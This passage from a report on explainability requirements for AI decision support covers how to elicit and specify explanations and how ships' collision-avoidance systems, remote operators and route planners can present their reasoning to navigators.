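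The interviewees ranked the features differently but largely agreed on which ones mattered. The researchers then compared the answers with an earlier statistical analysis of data on icebreaker assistance. Ice conditions, such as ridged ice, were a major influence in both. Characteristics of the ship, such as its engine power, had more weight in the interviews than in the data.

If a support tool were built from the data alone, its explanations would refer mainly to the ice, and a captain looking at a weakly powered ship would think the tool had missed something. The captain might be right, since such data are often limited in quality and quantity, or might be giving engine power too much weight. Four interviews aren't enough to determine which. But the developer can learn from them what captains will look for, and can at least make the explanations state whether the tool takes engine power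 into account.

The method depends on memory, but people tidy up their stories afterwards, and the outcome affects what they recall of their reasons. Experts also choose cases that stood out, so the method provides little information about routine work, such as a tired officer's fifth crossing of a watch, when the officer may be most inclined to accept wrong advice. It also requires a skilled interviewer and a long conversation with each expert, which keeps the number of participants small.

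### Starting from the goals of the work

Endsley developed goal-directed task analysis for her research on situation awareness. The analyst interviews experts about their goals, breaks each goal into the decisions that serve it, and lists the information each decision requires at the three levels of awareness. The analysis leaves out particular incidents and equipment. On a ship's bridge, for example, one goal is to pass other ships safely, and one decision within it is whether to give way. To decide, the officer has to perceive the other ship's bearing and range, understand which ship the rules require to act, and foresee where both ships will be in ten minutes.

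The result is a tree of goals, decisions and information that stays valid when the equipment changes. It covers what a person needs to know to do the job, but not what that person needs to know about a machine that does part of it. For each decision, the analyst also has to identify which information the officer will no longer gather personally once the system gives advice. Those items are the most likely content for an explanation. The tree also doesn't show how long each decision takes, so a designer can't use it to work out how much an officer has time to read.

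The two people who used task analysis at Daimler Truck struggled at this further step to identify where in the workflow explanations belonged and to connect the general aim of explainability with particular functions of the truck. Two people are too few to show that the method fails, and neither had much experience with AI. Their difficulty suggests that task analysis works better when the analyst already knows which decisions the system will influence.

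### Questions, scenarios and a hidden human

Another approach is to collect the questions users would ask. It starts with a list of standard questions, such as why the system did this, why it didn't do that, what would change its advice, how certain that advice is and what data it used. Users choose the ones that matter in their work and put them into their own words. Questions work well as requirements because a tester can check whether the system answers them.

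Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, build on two such questions, using the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store. An operator who sees the robot change route asks why it went to one place instead of another. An inspector asks why it can't go to a certain spot, to check that it will refuse to go too close to a storage drum. Similarly, the officer on the crossing watch might ask why the system advises starboard and not port, and a surveyor might ask why it won't advise a turn towards shallow water. The officer and the surveyor ask about the same software but have different jobs, so a list of questions drawn only from officers would probably leave out the surveyor's.

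Users who can tick as many questions on a list as they like will tick most of them, and the why-not mentality returns. They may also tick questions that they would never have time to ask. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that a system should give less detail in an emergency, when reading could use up the time needed to prevent harm. A paper list doesn't show which questions users would have time for unless the interviewer also asks how many seconds they would have.

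A scenario supplies that context. In an earlier study, summarised by Luckcuck and colleagues, researchers presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios from safety-critical nuclear work, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things. Because a scenario describes a particular situation, people are more likely to name specific information than to say yes out of politeness.

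Luckcuck and colleagues also mention a related technique, in which researchers use short stories to ask about ethical questions indirectly. They do this because people tend to give answers that make them look good. An officer is unlikely to admit to ignoring alarms, but may readily describe what "a colleague" would do if the advice appeared during a phone call. Both techniques are limited because a scenario contains only the difficulties its writer thought of.

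Developers can also show experts a mock-up on a screen. In the Wizard of Oz technique, a hidden person produces the output of a system that does not exist yet. For example, an instructor in the next room might watch the traffic in a ship simulator and type advice and reasons, while the officer on the simulated bridge believes that software is responding. The developers learn which reasons the officer reads, what the officer asks for, and at what point in the encounter. They can also include wrong advice on purpose.

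The hidden human instructor can understand unexpected questions and answer them sensibly, so the developers may end up with requirements that no available software can meet. To prevent this, the instructor can work from a fixed set of messages that the planned system could generate. The deception must also be properly explained to the participants afterwards. Developers learn less from static mock-ups, which show a screen that does not react.

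### Watching the work

A Norwegian project used several of these methods in turn. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the developers of a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Specially trained clinicians normally judge this risk by watching the child, and can usually diagnose the disorder confidently only when the child is one to two years old. Over 18 months, the researchers interviewed the developers, sat in on ten of their meetings and spent 73 hours observing clinicians at work.

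The team first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need in order to trust the system, but the clinicians couldn't say. Mock-ups did not help either, because the clinicians knew too little about AI to imagine using it and were busy with real patients. The developers then gave the clinicians a working version that displayed only the risk, with no explanation, and waited for questions. The head of the clinic allowed this for up to ten infants, and the developers recruited nine. The clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

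The team learned almost nothing from the first infant's case, because the system predicted a risk of 1% and the clinicians agreed. It also predicted 1% for the second infant, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike". The developers had expected requests for technical detail about the model, and several later admitted they had assumed that clinicians wanted to know the same things they did.

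The team then spent three days watching how clinicians reached their judgements. In one case, a clinician saw signs of the disorder that her two colleagues had missed. She replayed ten seconds of the video three times, pointing at the screen and saying almost nothing, until both agreed with her. An interview would hardly have revealed this, because the clinicians never put into words what they were seeing. The developers concluded that the system should point to the seconds that raised its risk estimate, so that clinicians could replay them and judge for themselves.

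By the third infant, the display included a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second window. The clinicians immediately used it to find and replay the end of the video, where the predicted risk was highest. For the eighth infant, the system predicted a risk of 76%, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. One of them replayed the video and further assessed the child's movements. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to watch the child more closely.

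Sporsem and colleagues call the result an evaluative requirement, which specifies what evidence a system must show so that experts can compare its output with their own assessment. They warn that clinicians who see the model pick out the same moments as they would may assume that it reasons as they do and trust it too much.

This evidence is limited. The study covers three clinicians in one hospital, two of the researchers had taken part in the project, and the hospital and university may profit from the system. It also doesn't establish whether the model or the clinicians were right about the eighth infant, so it can't show whether the graph led to better decisions. The evidence on how to draw out requirements is stronger, because clinicians who had no answer to a direct question started asking precise questions once the system disagreed with them.

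This seems to contradict the 2025 comparison, in which interviews were the most efficient method. Sporsem and colleagues note that the comparison left out observation, but familiarity probably explains more of the difference. The company already used the personnel software, so its staff could remember what had puzzled them, while the clinicians had to imagine a kind of system they had never used. Most officers would be in the clinicians' position when a shipping company first considers software that advises on manoeuvres, so interviews about the software itself should come after the officers have used it, even if only in a simulator.

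Observation is slow, needs permission, and can miss rare events. Observing nine infants turned up one serious disagreement, and months on a ship's bridge might not include a single dangerous crossing. People may also behave differently when watched. For rare and dangerous situations, a simulator is the practical substitute, with observers noting where the officer looks and what the officer asks. Real voyages are still useful for finding what a simulator leaves out, such as the paperwork and phone calls that compete for the officer's attention.

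### From a remark to a requirement

Once developers know what users need, they have to write it down in a form that others can build and test. At Daimler Truck, requirements that were vague when first elicited stayed vague in the later steps. Participants could not tell how to measure them, and when checking them often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help a driver. In *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues propose a written template supported by guidance and short scenarios. They tried it on software that uses sensors in the operating theatre to recognise the current phase of an operation. They found the process too complicated in the first trial and removed unnecessary detail.

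Maximilian Köhl and colleagues proposed the simplest published template, a single sentence, in 2019. As Sporsem and colleagues quote it, the sentence has five slots: the system, the target group, the context, what needs explaining, and the aspect of it that matters. Under the 2026 guideline by Obaidi and colleagues, the writer also states the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome, with measurable criteria, so that an engineer can build and test the result.

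Suppose an officer says the following after a voyage with a collision-avoidance system. The remark and all the figures based on it are invented.

> "It told me to come to starboard for a ship that had already turned away. I'd have liked to know it was going by an old report."

An analyst in a hurry might write a requirement as vague as "the system shall explain its advice better." Obaidi and colleagues found a similar one that asked for explanations to make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It didn't specify which parts were difficult, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check them. Developers rated it lowest of the requirements for ease of implementation, although its writer had used a language-model tool designed to enforce the guideline.

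A better analyst goes back to the officer and reconstructs the incident. The officer noticed the other ship's lights change and had to decide whether to believe the screen or the window. The reason for the turn was clear enough, since the system wanted to avoid a crossing ship. What the officer lacked was the age of the information. In Köhl's sentence, the system is the collision-avoidance software, the target group is officers of the watch, and the context is a watch under way with advice on the display. The thing that needs explaining is the course and speed that the software assumes for the other ship, and the aspect is where these came from and how old they are. Adding the items from the guideline gives this:

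| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | The officer of the watch |
| Trigger | The system advises a manoeuvre to avoid another ship |
| Content | The source (radar or AIS) and the age in seconds of the course and speed that the system assumes for that ship |
| Time limit | On the radar display within one second of the advice, and for as long as the advice remains there |
| Pass criterion | In a simulator, at least 18 of 20 officers judge correctly, within ten seconds each time, whether the data behind four pieces of advice are more than a minute old |

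The threshold is one minute because a large ship under way normally sends an AIS report every few seconds, so a minute without one suggests that something is wrong. In that minute, a ship making 16 knots covers more than a quarter of a mile, over half of the CPA on the crossing watch.

An officer who guesses each time has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right, so about one in a group of 20 guessers would succeed. Guessing therefore can't plausibly explain 18 successes, the pass criterion. But if exactly 18 of 20 officers succeed, the true success rate among all officers could still be as low as 68% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). A company that needs more certainty has to test more people.

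The criterion tests only whether officers understand the display. Testing whether they then reject advice based on old data requires a separate trial. Obaidi and colleagues also leave correctness out of their guideline, because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what the user needs. The analyst has to show the finished requirement to the officer who made the remark, and to others, since one person's complaint may be unusual. A short survey is suitable at this stage for finding out how many officers have had the same trouble.

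Adding an explanation may also be the wrong response. Obaidi and colleagues distinguish three ways to respond to a user's need for explanation: answering the user directly, explaining within the software, and changing the system so that the need does not arise. As an example of the third, the collision-avoidance system could compare the AIS report with its own radar track and withhold its advice when the two disagree. The officer would then rarely have to check the age of the data, but would need to know immediately that the system had stopped advising and why.

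## What navigators and remote operators need to be told

Van de Merwe and colleagues (*Safety Science*, 2024) used goal-directed task analysis to list what people need to know when they supervise collision-avoidance software. The study is part of van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. The researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and analysed the COLREGs. They also drew on written procedures and case studies, and checked the results in workshops with experts (van de Merwe, 2023, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*). They first described how navigators avoid collisions today, then worked out what changes when software does the job and a person supervises it.

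Supervising an autonomous ship mainly changes how a person learns the facts. An officer who takes another ship's bearing, works out who must give way and chooses a turn knows the reasons by the time the ship turns. A supervisor sees the turn without having gone through those steps. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore concluded that supervisors will not understand the system's decisions without insight into how it processes information. Their list of the information supervisors need is partly inferred from how people navigate now, because hardly anybody had yet supervised an autonomous ship. It also doesn't settle how much of that information a display should show, or when.

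### Four stages and their layers

*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) organises the list using a model adapted from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). The original model divides the work of a person or a machine into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Engineers use it to decide which parts of a job to automate, whereas van de Merwe and colleagues use it to decide what a system should disclose. They rename the stages for ships as condition detection, condition analysis, action planning and action control. Each stage has its own layer of information, which a display can show or leave out.

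The table applies the layers to the crossing watch and adds a fishing boat with its nets out, almost stopped 2.4 miles east and 3 miles north of the officer. The shipping company in this example wants a closest point of approach (CPA) of at least one mile.

| Stage | Layer | What the officer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Condition detection | Detected objects | Cargo ship: 5.0 miles off, bearing 047°, heading west at 16 knots; radar and AIS agree; last AIS report 4 seconds old. Fishing boat: 3.8 miles off, bearing 039°, almost stopped; radar only. All sensors working |
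| Condition analysis | Risk picture | Cargo ship crossing from starboard, so own ship gives way; CPA 0.5 miles in 15 minutes, below the limit. Fishing boat clear on the present course, but close to the track after a starboard turn |
| Action planning | Planned actions | Turn to 030° now, hold for 12 minutes, return to north. Cargo ship passes at 1.5 miles, fishing boat at 1.2 |
| Action control | Execution | Turn under way, heading now 018°; predicted CPA with the cargo ship a little over one mile and increasing |

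The best order for the display differs from the order of the stages. Van de Merwe and colleagues start with the plan, which they treat as the minimum to show, because a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision. They then work backwards, adding the analysis and finally the input data.

With only the planning layer, the officer on the crossing watch knows where the ship will go but may wonder why it should return to north after exactly 12 minutes. The analysis layer shows that if the ship stayed on 030°, it would pass about 0.6 miles from the fishing boat. The officer may also wonder why the turn is so large, since 16 degrees would be enough for a CPA of one mile. The rules require a turn that the other ship will notice, so the analysis layer has to include the rule as well as the distances. A contrastive explanation, which compares the advice with a rejected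 option, could add that a turn to port would cut the CPA to 0.3 miles.

The detection layer lets the officer check what went into the calculation. If a second fishing boat is visible from the window but missing from the list, the officer knows that the plan ignores it. The last layer matters more when the system steers, because it is then the only sign that the ship is following the plan. An officer who gives the helm order can watch the compass instead.

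A navigator built 70 situations in a simulator to test the designs, covering head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters and some with no collision risk. Two other navigators spent a day and a half checking whether these were realistic. Another two looked at five of the situations with the layers displayed and said aloud how they thought the system would resolve each one. That is a good test of a display, because a navigator who predicts the wrong manoeuvre has misunderstood the system. But none of the situations included bad weather or a technical failure, so the navigators had no reason to use the sensor information for its main purpose, which is to find out when something is broken.

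### What navigators said after using an adviser

Software that advises an officer needs less supervision than software that steers, but the officer still has to judge its advice. *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 19 Swedish navigators who had just tried an advisory system in a simulator at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. They worked in groups of three, each commanding one of three ships in the same waters. They sailed some of the 25-minute scenarios as usual and others with Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a program from the equipment maker Wärtsilä that suggested changes of course or speed. Each group then discussed the experience in an interview of about an hour.

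The navigators most valued a function called "play ahead", which simulated a manoeuvre, showed how the traffic would develop and helped them see when they could return to their route. They said existing equipment didn't offer this. The function showed consequences rather than reasons, and participants used it to confirm or challenge the plan they already had.

Participants liked AIM when its suggestions matched their own plans, and one called it a "buddy". They quickly dismissed it when a suggestion contradicted their plans early in a scenario, and some called it potentially dangerous. Participants whose first suggestions had matched their plans seemed to tolerate later mismatches better. The entomologists in Nourani and colleagues' experiment reacted similarly to early errors.

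Participants called AIM a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it arrived at its suggestions. They also wanted to be told clearly what it could and could not do. They knew that more information could overload them, and some opposed adding any more functions or screens. They said many officers don't understand all the functions of the electronic charts they already have, so better training should come first.

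Their main criticism was that AIM's calculations were based on other ships keeping their course and speed, and left out encounters between those ships. On the crossing watch, the cargo ship will pass 0.4 miles from the fishing boat in about five minutes. It may well alter course to give the nets more room, and then the planned 1.5 miles no longer holds. An experienced officer would expect this. The participants all agreed that AIM had no "seamanship", which they associated with an overview of the situation that includes how one's own manoeuvre affects others. An explanation can't supply this overview, but it can state the assumption about course and speed so that the officer knows what to watch for.

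Navigators also need to know why the system is giving no advice. The researchers set AIM to a CPA of 0.5 miles and a time to CPA (TCPA) of 20 to 24 minutes. The CPA in the crossing watch is half a mile, exactly at that distance limit. If the cargo ship's reported speed were 17 knots instead of 16, the CPA would be above 0.6 miles, and the officer might see no advice. An officer who didn't know the limit might take this to mean that the crossing was comfortable.

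The study is limited as a guide to what navigators want. All the participants were men trained in Sweden, seven were students, and 15 of the 19 already had a positive attitude to automated decision support. Wärtsilä provided technical support. The weather was calm and clear in every scenario, and AIM received data from AIS but not from radar. Students may have hesitated to contradict senior officers in a group interview, although the researchers made sure that everybody answered the main questions. The requests for reasons are still notable because they came from people who enjoyed using the program.

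### What is particular to the sea

The COLREGs don't put numbers on "early", "substantial" or "safe", so officers must judge what these words mean. For *Safe Vessel Operations*, Dreyer interviewed eight Norwegian navigators about what they understand by a safe speed. The rules are deliberately vague, since rigid ones would be endlessly complicated, but their legal meaning can then differ from how navigators avoid each other in practice. Dreyer describes navigators as under pressure to follow convention to avoid a collision, and to follow the law to avoid prosecution if something goes wrong.

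Software has to replace each vague word in a rule with a number. An explanation that only names the rule isn't enough, because the officer may accept the rule but dispute the number. On the crossing watch, the display could show that the system treats a turn of 30 degrees as "substantial" and a CPA of one mile as "safe". In a narrow strait with ships on all sides, an officer could then see that the advice to turn comes from a limit meant for open water.

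Officers also settle encounters by talking to each other. *What is your Intention* analyses VHF radio conversations about avoiding collisions to see what good seamanship means in practice. Suppose the cargo ship's officer agrees by radio to slow down and let the northbound ship pass ahead. Collision-avoidance software that does not receive the conversation will still assume 16 knots and advise a turn to starboard. The officer needs to see that assumption, and preferably be able to correct it. Some navigators in the Chalmers study suggested that ships exchange their planned routes electronically, which would help only as long as ships kept to the routes they sent.

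Ships respond slowly, so early information is valuable, but most encounters also leave time to read it. If the officer on the crossing watch delayed the turn by six minutes, the CPA would still be about 1.1 miles. After a little more than seven minutes, a 30-degree turn would no longer give a full mile. These figures assume that the ship turns instantly, but a large ship needs some of that time to begin to swing. A display could show the latest moment for the planned turn, calculated from the ship's own turning characteristics. An officer with five minutes can look out of the window, compare the radar with AIS and perhaps call the master.

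The position data may be wrong, by accident or because somebody has falsified it. In spoofing, an attacker transmits false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. Suppose false satellite signals shift the officer's ship half a mile east on its own screen. If the system calculates the CPA from that position and the cargo ship's AIS report, the result rises from 0.5 to 0.8 miles. Radar measures the distance between the two ships directly, so the radar CPA remains 0.5. Either figure looks plausible alone, and only the disagreement reveals the fault. A system that merges the two sources into one number hides that disagreement from the officer.

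### The operator ashore

An officer on the bridge can check all four layers independently by looking out of the window. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, notes that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board, and so depend more on the technology. An officer on board feels the ship roll and hears the engine change speed, while an operator ashore has only what the sensors and the data link deliver. The layer of detected objects, which an officer with a clear view can often skip, is therefore the operator's whole picture of the sea. The operator also needs to know how old that picture is, because a frozen video image of a calm sea looks much like a live one.

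The operator also needs to know about the ship itself. *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring* reports a goal-directed task analysis with 31 experts, who averaged nearly ten years' experience at sea. It criticises the industry for focusing on visual and navigational awareness and leaving remote staff without support for monitoring the engine room. Navigation also depends on the engine. Halving speed would also clear the cargo ship on the crossing watch, but slowing a large ship takes time, and a plan that relies on changing speed fails if the engine can't respond. An operator supervising a ship without a crew couldn't phone the engine room, as an officer on board could.

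According to *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, a master ashore may oversee one or more vessels and must intervene if the navigation system makes a wrong decision. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2024) reports a simulator study of such interventions. Its 32 participants, some navigators and others gamers, watched one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. In one task the automation detected the event and handed over control, while in the other participants had to notice it themselves.

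Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time, and without decision support. Long monitoring affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance, and neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. These results from Veitch and colleagues are a reason to provide decision support ashore. The time windows were also so short that an operator could use little of the table at the worst moment. With 20 seconds left, an operator who has been watching two other ships needs to know which ship is in trouble, what it is about to hit, how long remains and what the system proposes. The age of the AIS report matters only if it casts doubt on one of those items.

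Remote operators do more than handle emergencies. *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026), a study of ferries in Gothenburg, argues that the operator supervises, communicates and makes limited interventions rather than continuously driving the ferry from ashore. The operator does all of this using second-hand information. An explanation for this operator should therefore state which interventions are still possible. Van de Merwe's 2023 presentation makes a related point, drawn from Endsley, that transparency has limited effect if the person has no means of control.

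Handovers need particular care. Zhang and colleagues find that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. They also report evidence that operators feel more stress and make worse decisions when their picture of a situation differs from the system's. An operator who takes over in the middle of the turn to 030° needs to be told that the turn is deliberate and that the plan still includes a return to north. Otherwise the operator may mistake the turn for an error and steer back towards the danger. Van de Merwe also leaves open whether the supervisor should detect that a ship has gone beyond the conditions its system can handle, or whether the system should report it. A supervisor with several ships to watch and no direct view of the sea probably could not detect this reliably.

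### The officer who plans a route

An officer planning a voyage to save fuel has far more time than one avoiding a collision, and the system weighs fuel against arrival time and weather. In *Autonomy aweigh*, Zoubir, Gruner and colleagues (2025) asked seafarers to plan three voyages of two to five days using as little fuel as possible. Twenty worked in a bridge simulator while also keeping watch, and 48 worked online. Everyone used a plain digital chart, a decision-support system that suggested routes, and a version of that system that let them move the route's waypoints and recalculated fuel use and travel time after each saved change.

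Seafarers did not trust the suggested routes significantly more than the plain chart. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the simulator was 3.9 for the chart, 4.0 for the suggestions and 5.0 when seafarers could edit the route. Online, trust rose from 4.1 to 4.4 with editing. The same system made the suggestions with and without editing, so the increase did not come from better advice. Some of it may reflect a feeling of control, which also rose. Editing also works as an explanation. An officer who drags a waypoint north and sees the predicted fuel use climb has learned why the system stayed south. The ratings don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

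Of the 20 simulator participants interviewed, 16 talked about access to the underlying data. For example, they compared wave heights with the suggested route to work out how the system had chosen it. Eleven said their ability to handle the situation was limited, mainly by missing information such as how recent the weather data was. One suggested route went through the Strait of Messina but did not account for the requirement that ships there take a pilot. Even a perfect explanation of the route in terms of fuel and waves would not have revealed this omission.

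Zoubir and colleagues conclude that these seafarers based their trust on cross-checking the output and preferred this to reliability scores from the system, though some asked for a traffic-light display of the system's confidence. The combined group of 66 wanted machines to do part of the work. On a six-point scale with a neutral point of 3.5, they rated automatic data gathering at 3.9, automatic analysis at 4.0 and automatic decisions at 2.8.

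A planned route also has to satisfy people other than the officer. Zoubir and colleagues suggest that the system record the reasons for a choice, such as the trade-off between time and fuel, for others on board and ashore. An officer who arrives six hours late to save fuel may need that record to explain the delay to the company.

### How much to show

The seafarers who wanted raw weather data and the navigators who called AIM a black box both had good reasons to ask for more information. They remain responsible for the ship, and when a display shows only selected facts, the parts of the advice they can check are fixed before the voyage begins. But van de Merwe and colleagues argue that showing everything at once would probably overload a supervisor, and van de Merwe's presentation adds that important items can be missed among the rest. Single items aren't enough either, since they may not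 fully explain the reasoning. An experiment with 34 navigators in van de Merwe's thesis found that the layers of information affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

Zhang and colleagues propose adaptive transparency, in which the system estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. This could reduce clutter in an emergency, but if the software mistakes a worried operator for an overloaded one, it might hide the data that the operator is looking for. If items come and go, the operator also can't tell whether a missing warning means that all is well or that the software has hidden it. Layers of explanation that the officer opens by hand avoid this problem and seem safer when there are minutes to spare, especially for the route planner.

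When people have to open layers by hand, they look deeper only if they suspect something. The officers of the Royal Majesty suspected nothing for more than 34 hours. A display that starts with the plan puts input data last, so a faulty input is in the layer a busy officer is least likely to open. The sensible remedy is to show exceptions at the top. The details can stay closed while radar and AIS agree and all sensors work. When radar and AIS disagree, or the position no longer comes from satellites, the display should show this beside the advice, where the officer will see it.

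This rule also needs limits. Officers will learn to ignore a display that reports every brief disagreement between radar and AIS, so somebody has to decide how large a difference counts and test that choice at sea. And the software can't detect every fault. If radar and AIS both miss a wooden boat, for example, there is no disagreement to report. An officer on the bridge may still see the boat's light, but an operator ashore will see it only if a camera picks it up.

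## How a collision-avoidance system can explain its manoeuvre

A collision-avoidance system can easily display that it will turn to 030°, because it has already calculated the plan. Explaining why is harder, and how much harder depends on how the system chose the turn. Some systems compare options by adding up penalties, so a designer can find the reasons in the sums. Others learned to steer through millions of simulated steps and contain no list of reasons.

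### A planner that adds up costs

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, generate explanations from a widely used planner of the first type, called simulation-based model predictive control. The planner starts with a set of options, each a fixed change to the course and speed that the autopilot would otherwise follow. It simulates where each option would take the ship, predicts where the other ships will go, and gives each option a penalty. It then follows the lowest-penalty option for five seconds and repeats the calculation.

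The cost has seven parts. One covers the risk of collision with moving objects and two cover the COLREGs. Two more penalise departures from the autopilot's course and speed, and the last two penalise changes from the previous course and speed, which discourages the ship from weaving about. If *τ* is an option and each *f* is one part of the cost, the total cost is

*φ*(*τ*) = Σ *f*(*τ*),

and the planner proposes the option *τ*\* with the lowest total. Because the parts are simply added, the gap in cost between any two options splits exactly into seven smaller gaps, each with a meaning of its own. The explanation depends on this property. It would not work for a planner whose parts affected one another.

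### From costs to a reason

Research in the social sciences suggests that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A contrastive explanation answers this question by comparing the system's proposal, called the fact, with an alternative, called the foil. Listing every cause of a manoeuvre would take too long to read, but a contrastive explanation only has to cover what separates the two options.

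Jose and colleagues compare each proposal with the original route and with a manoeuvre of a particular type, such as a turn to port, a lower speed or a course closer to the original route. The software chooses the planner's option of that type with the lowest total cost. This keeps the comparison fair, since almost any turn to starboard looks good beside the worst possible turn to port.

The software then keeps only the costs on which the proposal beats the foil *τ*′:

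*F*exp = { *f* : *f*(*τ*\*) < *f*(*τ*′) }.

The proposal's total is never higher than the foil's, so at least one part must be lower, unless the two options are equal on every part. Next, the software picks the part with the largest saving:

*f*exp = argmin [ *f*(*τ*\*) − *f*(*τ*′) ], taken over *F*exp.

Every difference in this set is negative, so the lowest one is the greatest saving.

An officer would not know what a saving of eight cost units means, so the last step replaces the cost with a measure that seafarers know. This is the CPA for collision risk, the rule number for COLREG compliance, and the change of course or speed for deviations from the route. The software puts the measure into a prewritten sentence. The published list has no measure for the two costs of changing the previous command, so the method would need another sentence if one of those produced the largest saving.

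The system also has to explain a turn before the ship makes it. It simulates the traffic forward in five-second steps until the planner first departs from the original route, then explains that future decision. This gives the officer time to read the explanation, but the explanation may be wrong if another ship doesn't move as predicted.

### The crossing watch, with invented costs

Suppose the planner compares three options on the crossing watch. The costs below are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of changing the previous command. The CPA figures are for the cargo ship in the earlier example.

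| | Turn 30° to starboard (proposal) | Hold course | Turn 16° to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| COLREG compliance | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Deviation from the route | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| CPA with the cargo ship | 1.5 miles | 0.5 miles | 1.0 miles |

Compared with holding course, the proposed turn scores 8 points better on collision risk, 2 better on the rules, and 3 worse on deviation. The software keeps the two advantages, selects collision risk as the larger, and shows the officer that the turn gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of 1.5 miles instead of 0.5.

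Compared with the 16-degree turn, the proposal scores only 1 better on collision risk but 5 better on the rules, because this invented planner treats a small turn as a breach of Rule 16, which requires a give-way ship to take substantial action. The officer would therefore see the rule number instead of a distance. Both reasons are correct, but an officer who wonders whether to turn at all needs the distance, while one who would have made a smaller turn needs the rule.

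Neither sentence mentions the turn's disadvantages. The definition leaves out every part on which the foil is better, so the officer never sees the 3 for deviation. The explanation also omits that the turn takes the ship within 1.2 miles of the fishing boat instead of 2.4. One-sided reasons like these encourage overreliance. Adding the proposal's largest disadvantage, in this case the longer route, would take one more line and let the officer weigh it against the benefits.

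### What four senior officers made of it

Jose and colleagues tested the method with four mariners who had current or past certificates for senior deck posts. Each watched videos of four encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions: a head-on meeting, a crossing, a head-on meeting with two ships, and a crossing in which the ship had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another. The screen showed the proposal, both foils, the explanations and a table of the other ships. Participants could pause and rewind before choosing to accept the manoeuvre or to decline it and take over.

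All four officers accepted the proposal in both single-ship encounters. In the third trial, with two ships approaching head-on, three declined and one accepted. The three who declined wanted to talk to the other ships and make a different manoeuvre that would have broken one of the rules. One participant said the alternatives had made it easier to accept the proposal in this trial. In the last trial, three accepted and one declined.

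The third trial shows a limit of the method. A foil must be one of the planner's own options, which are courses and speeds, so it cannot be a radio call to another ship. The three officers rejected all of those options, so comparing them could not have answered their objection. The researchers had also programmed the other ships to sail straight on, so the trial does not show whether a call would have worked.

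Participants rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were unsure whether they had enough information to accept or decline a manoeuvre, and their ratings suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One participant said the trajectory alone had been enough in the first encounter and admitted paying little attention to the explanations. Another thought explanations would help in complex traffic and could shorten reaction times. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One saw no point in comparing the manoeuvre with a speed reduction because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other.

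These comments support offering explanations on request, at least in simple traffic. They can't show that explanations improved decisions, because every participant saw explanations in every trial and the paper doesn't establish which proposals deserved rejection. The researchers also warn that novelty may have raised the ratings. The simulated vessel was an eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots, and one participant expected comparisons to be more valuable on large, slow-responding ships, where a wrong choice is harder to undo. A study of four people watching videos is also unlikely to reveal the risk of passive acceptance, although Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, observed a tendency towards it when they added layers of information.

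### Whether the reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, so a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, if a coding error made the software turn to starboard, "to give way under Rule 15" would be a false explanation even if it sounded right to every officer on board.

Jose and colleagues' explanations are post hoc, produced by a separate step after the planner has finished. They are still largely faithful, because that step uses the same costs that decided the manoeuvre. The translation into nautical terms is the least faithful part. The collision cost is closely related to the CPA distance but not identical to it, since a cost of this kind can also reflect how soon the ships will meet. The planner might then prefer an option mainly because it delays a meeting, while the officer reads about a small difference in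 distance.

The method also doesn't explain the weights. If the designers weighted a breach of the rules five times as heavily as an extra mile, that choice affects every decision, but the officer can learn of it only from training or from many comparisons.

### A controller that has learned to steer

In reinforcement learning, software acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts itself to increase that reward. Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, used this method to train a controller to steer a simulated ship about 340 metres long towards a waypoint among up to six other vessels. The reward rose when the ship made progress and fell when another vessel entered an exclusive area around the ship's hull. This area extended farther ahead and to starboard than astern and to port.

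The system has two neural networks. The actor chooses the rudder angle. The critic estimates how much future reward that angle will bring, a number called the Q-value, and the actor learns by trying to raise it. An ordinary critic gives one Q-value that mixes progress with safety. Yoshioka and Hashimoto split theirs into a sum:

*Q* = *Q*waypoint + Σ *Q*i, with one *Q*i for each other ship.

A low value for a ship means the critic predicts danger from it, so a display can colour each ship by its value. The result resembles the cost table on the crossing watch, except that the software learned the numbers instead of a designer setting them.

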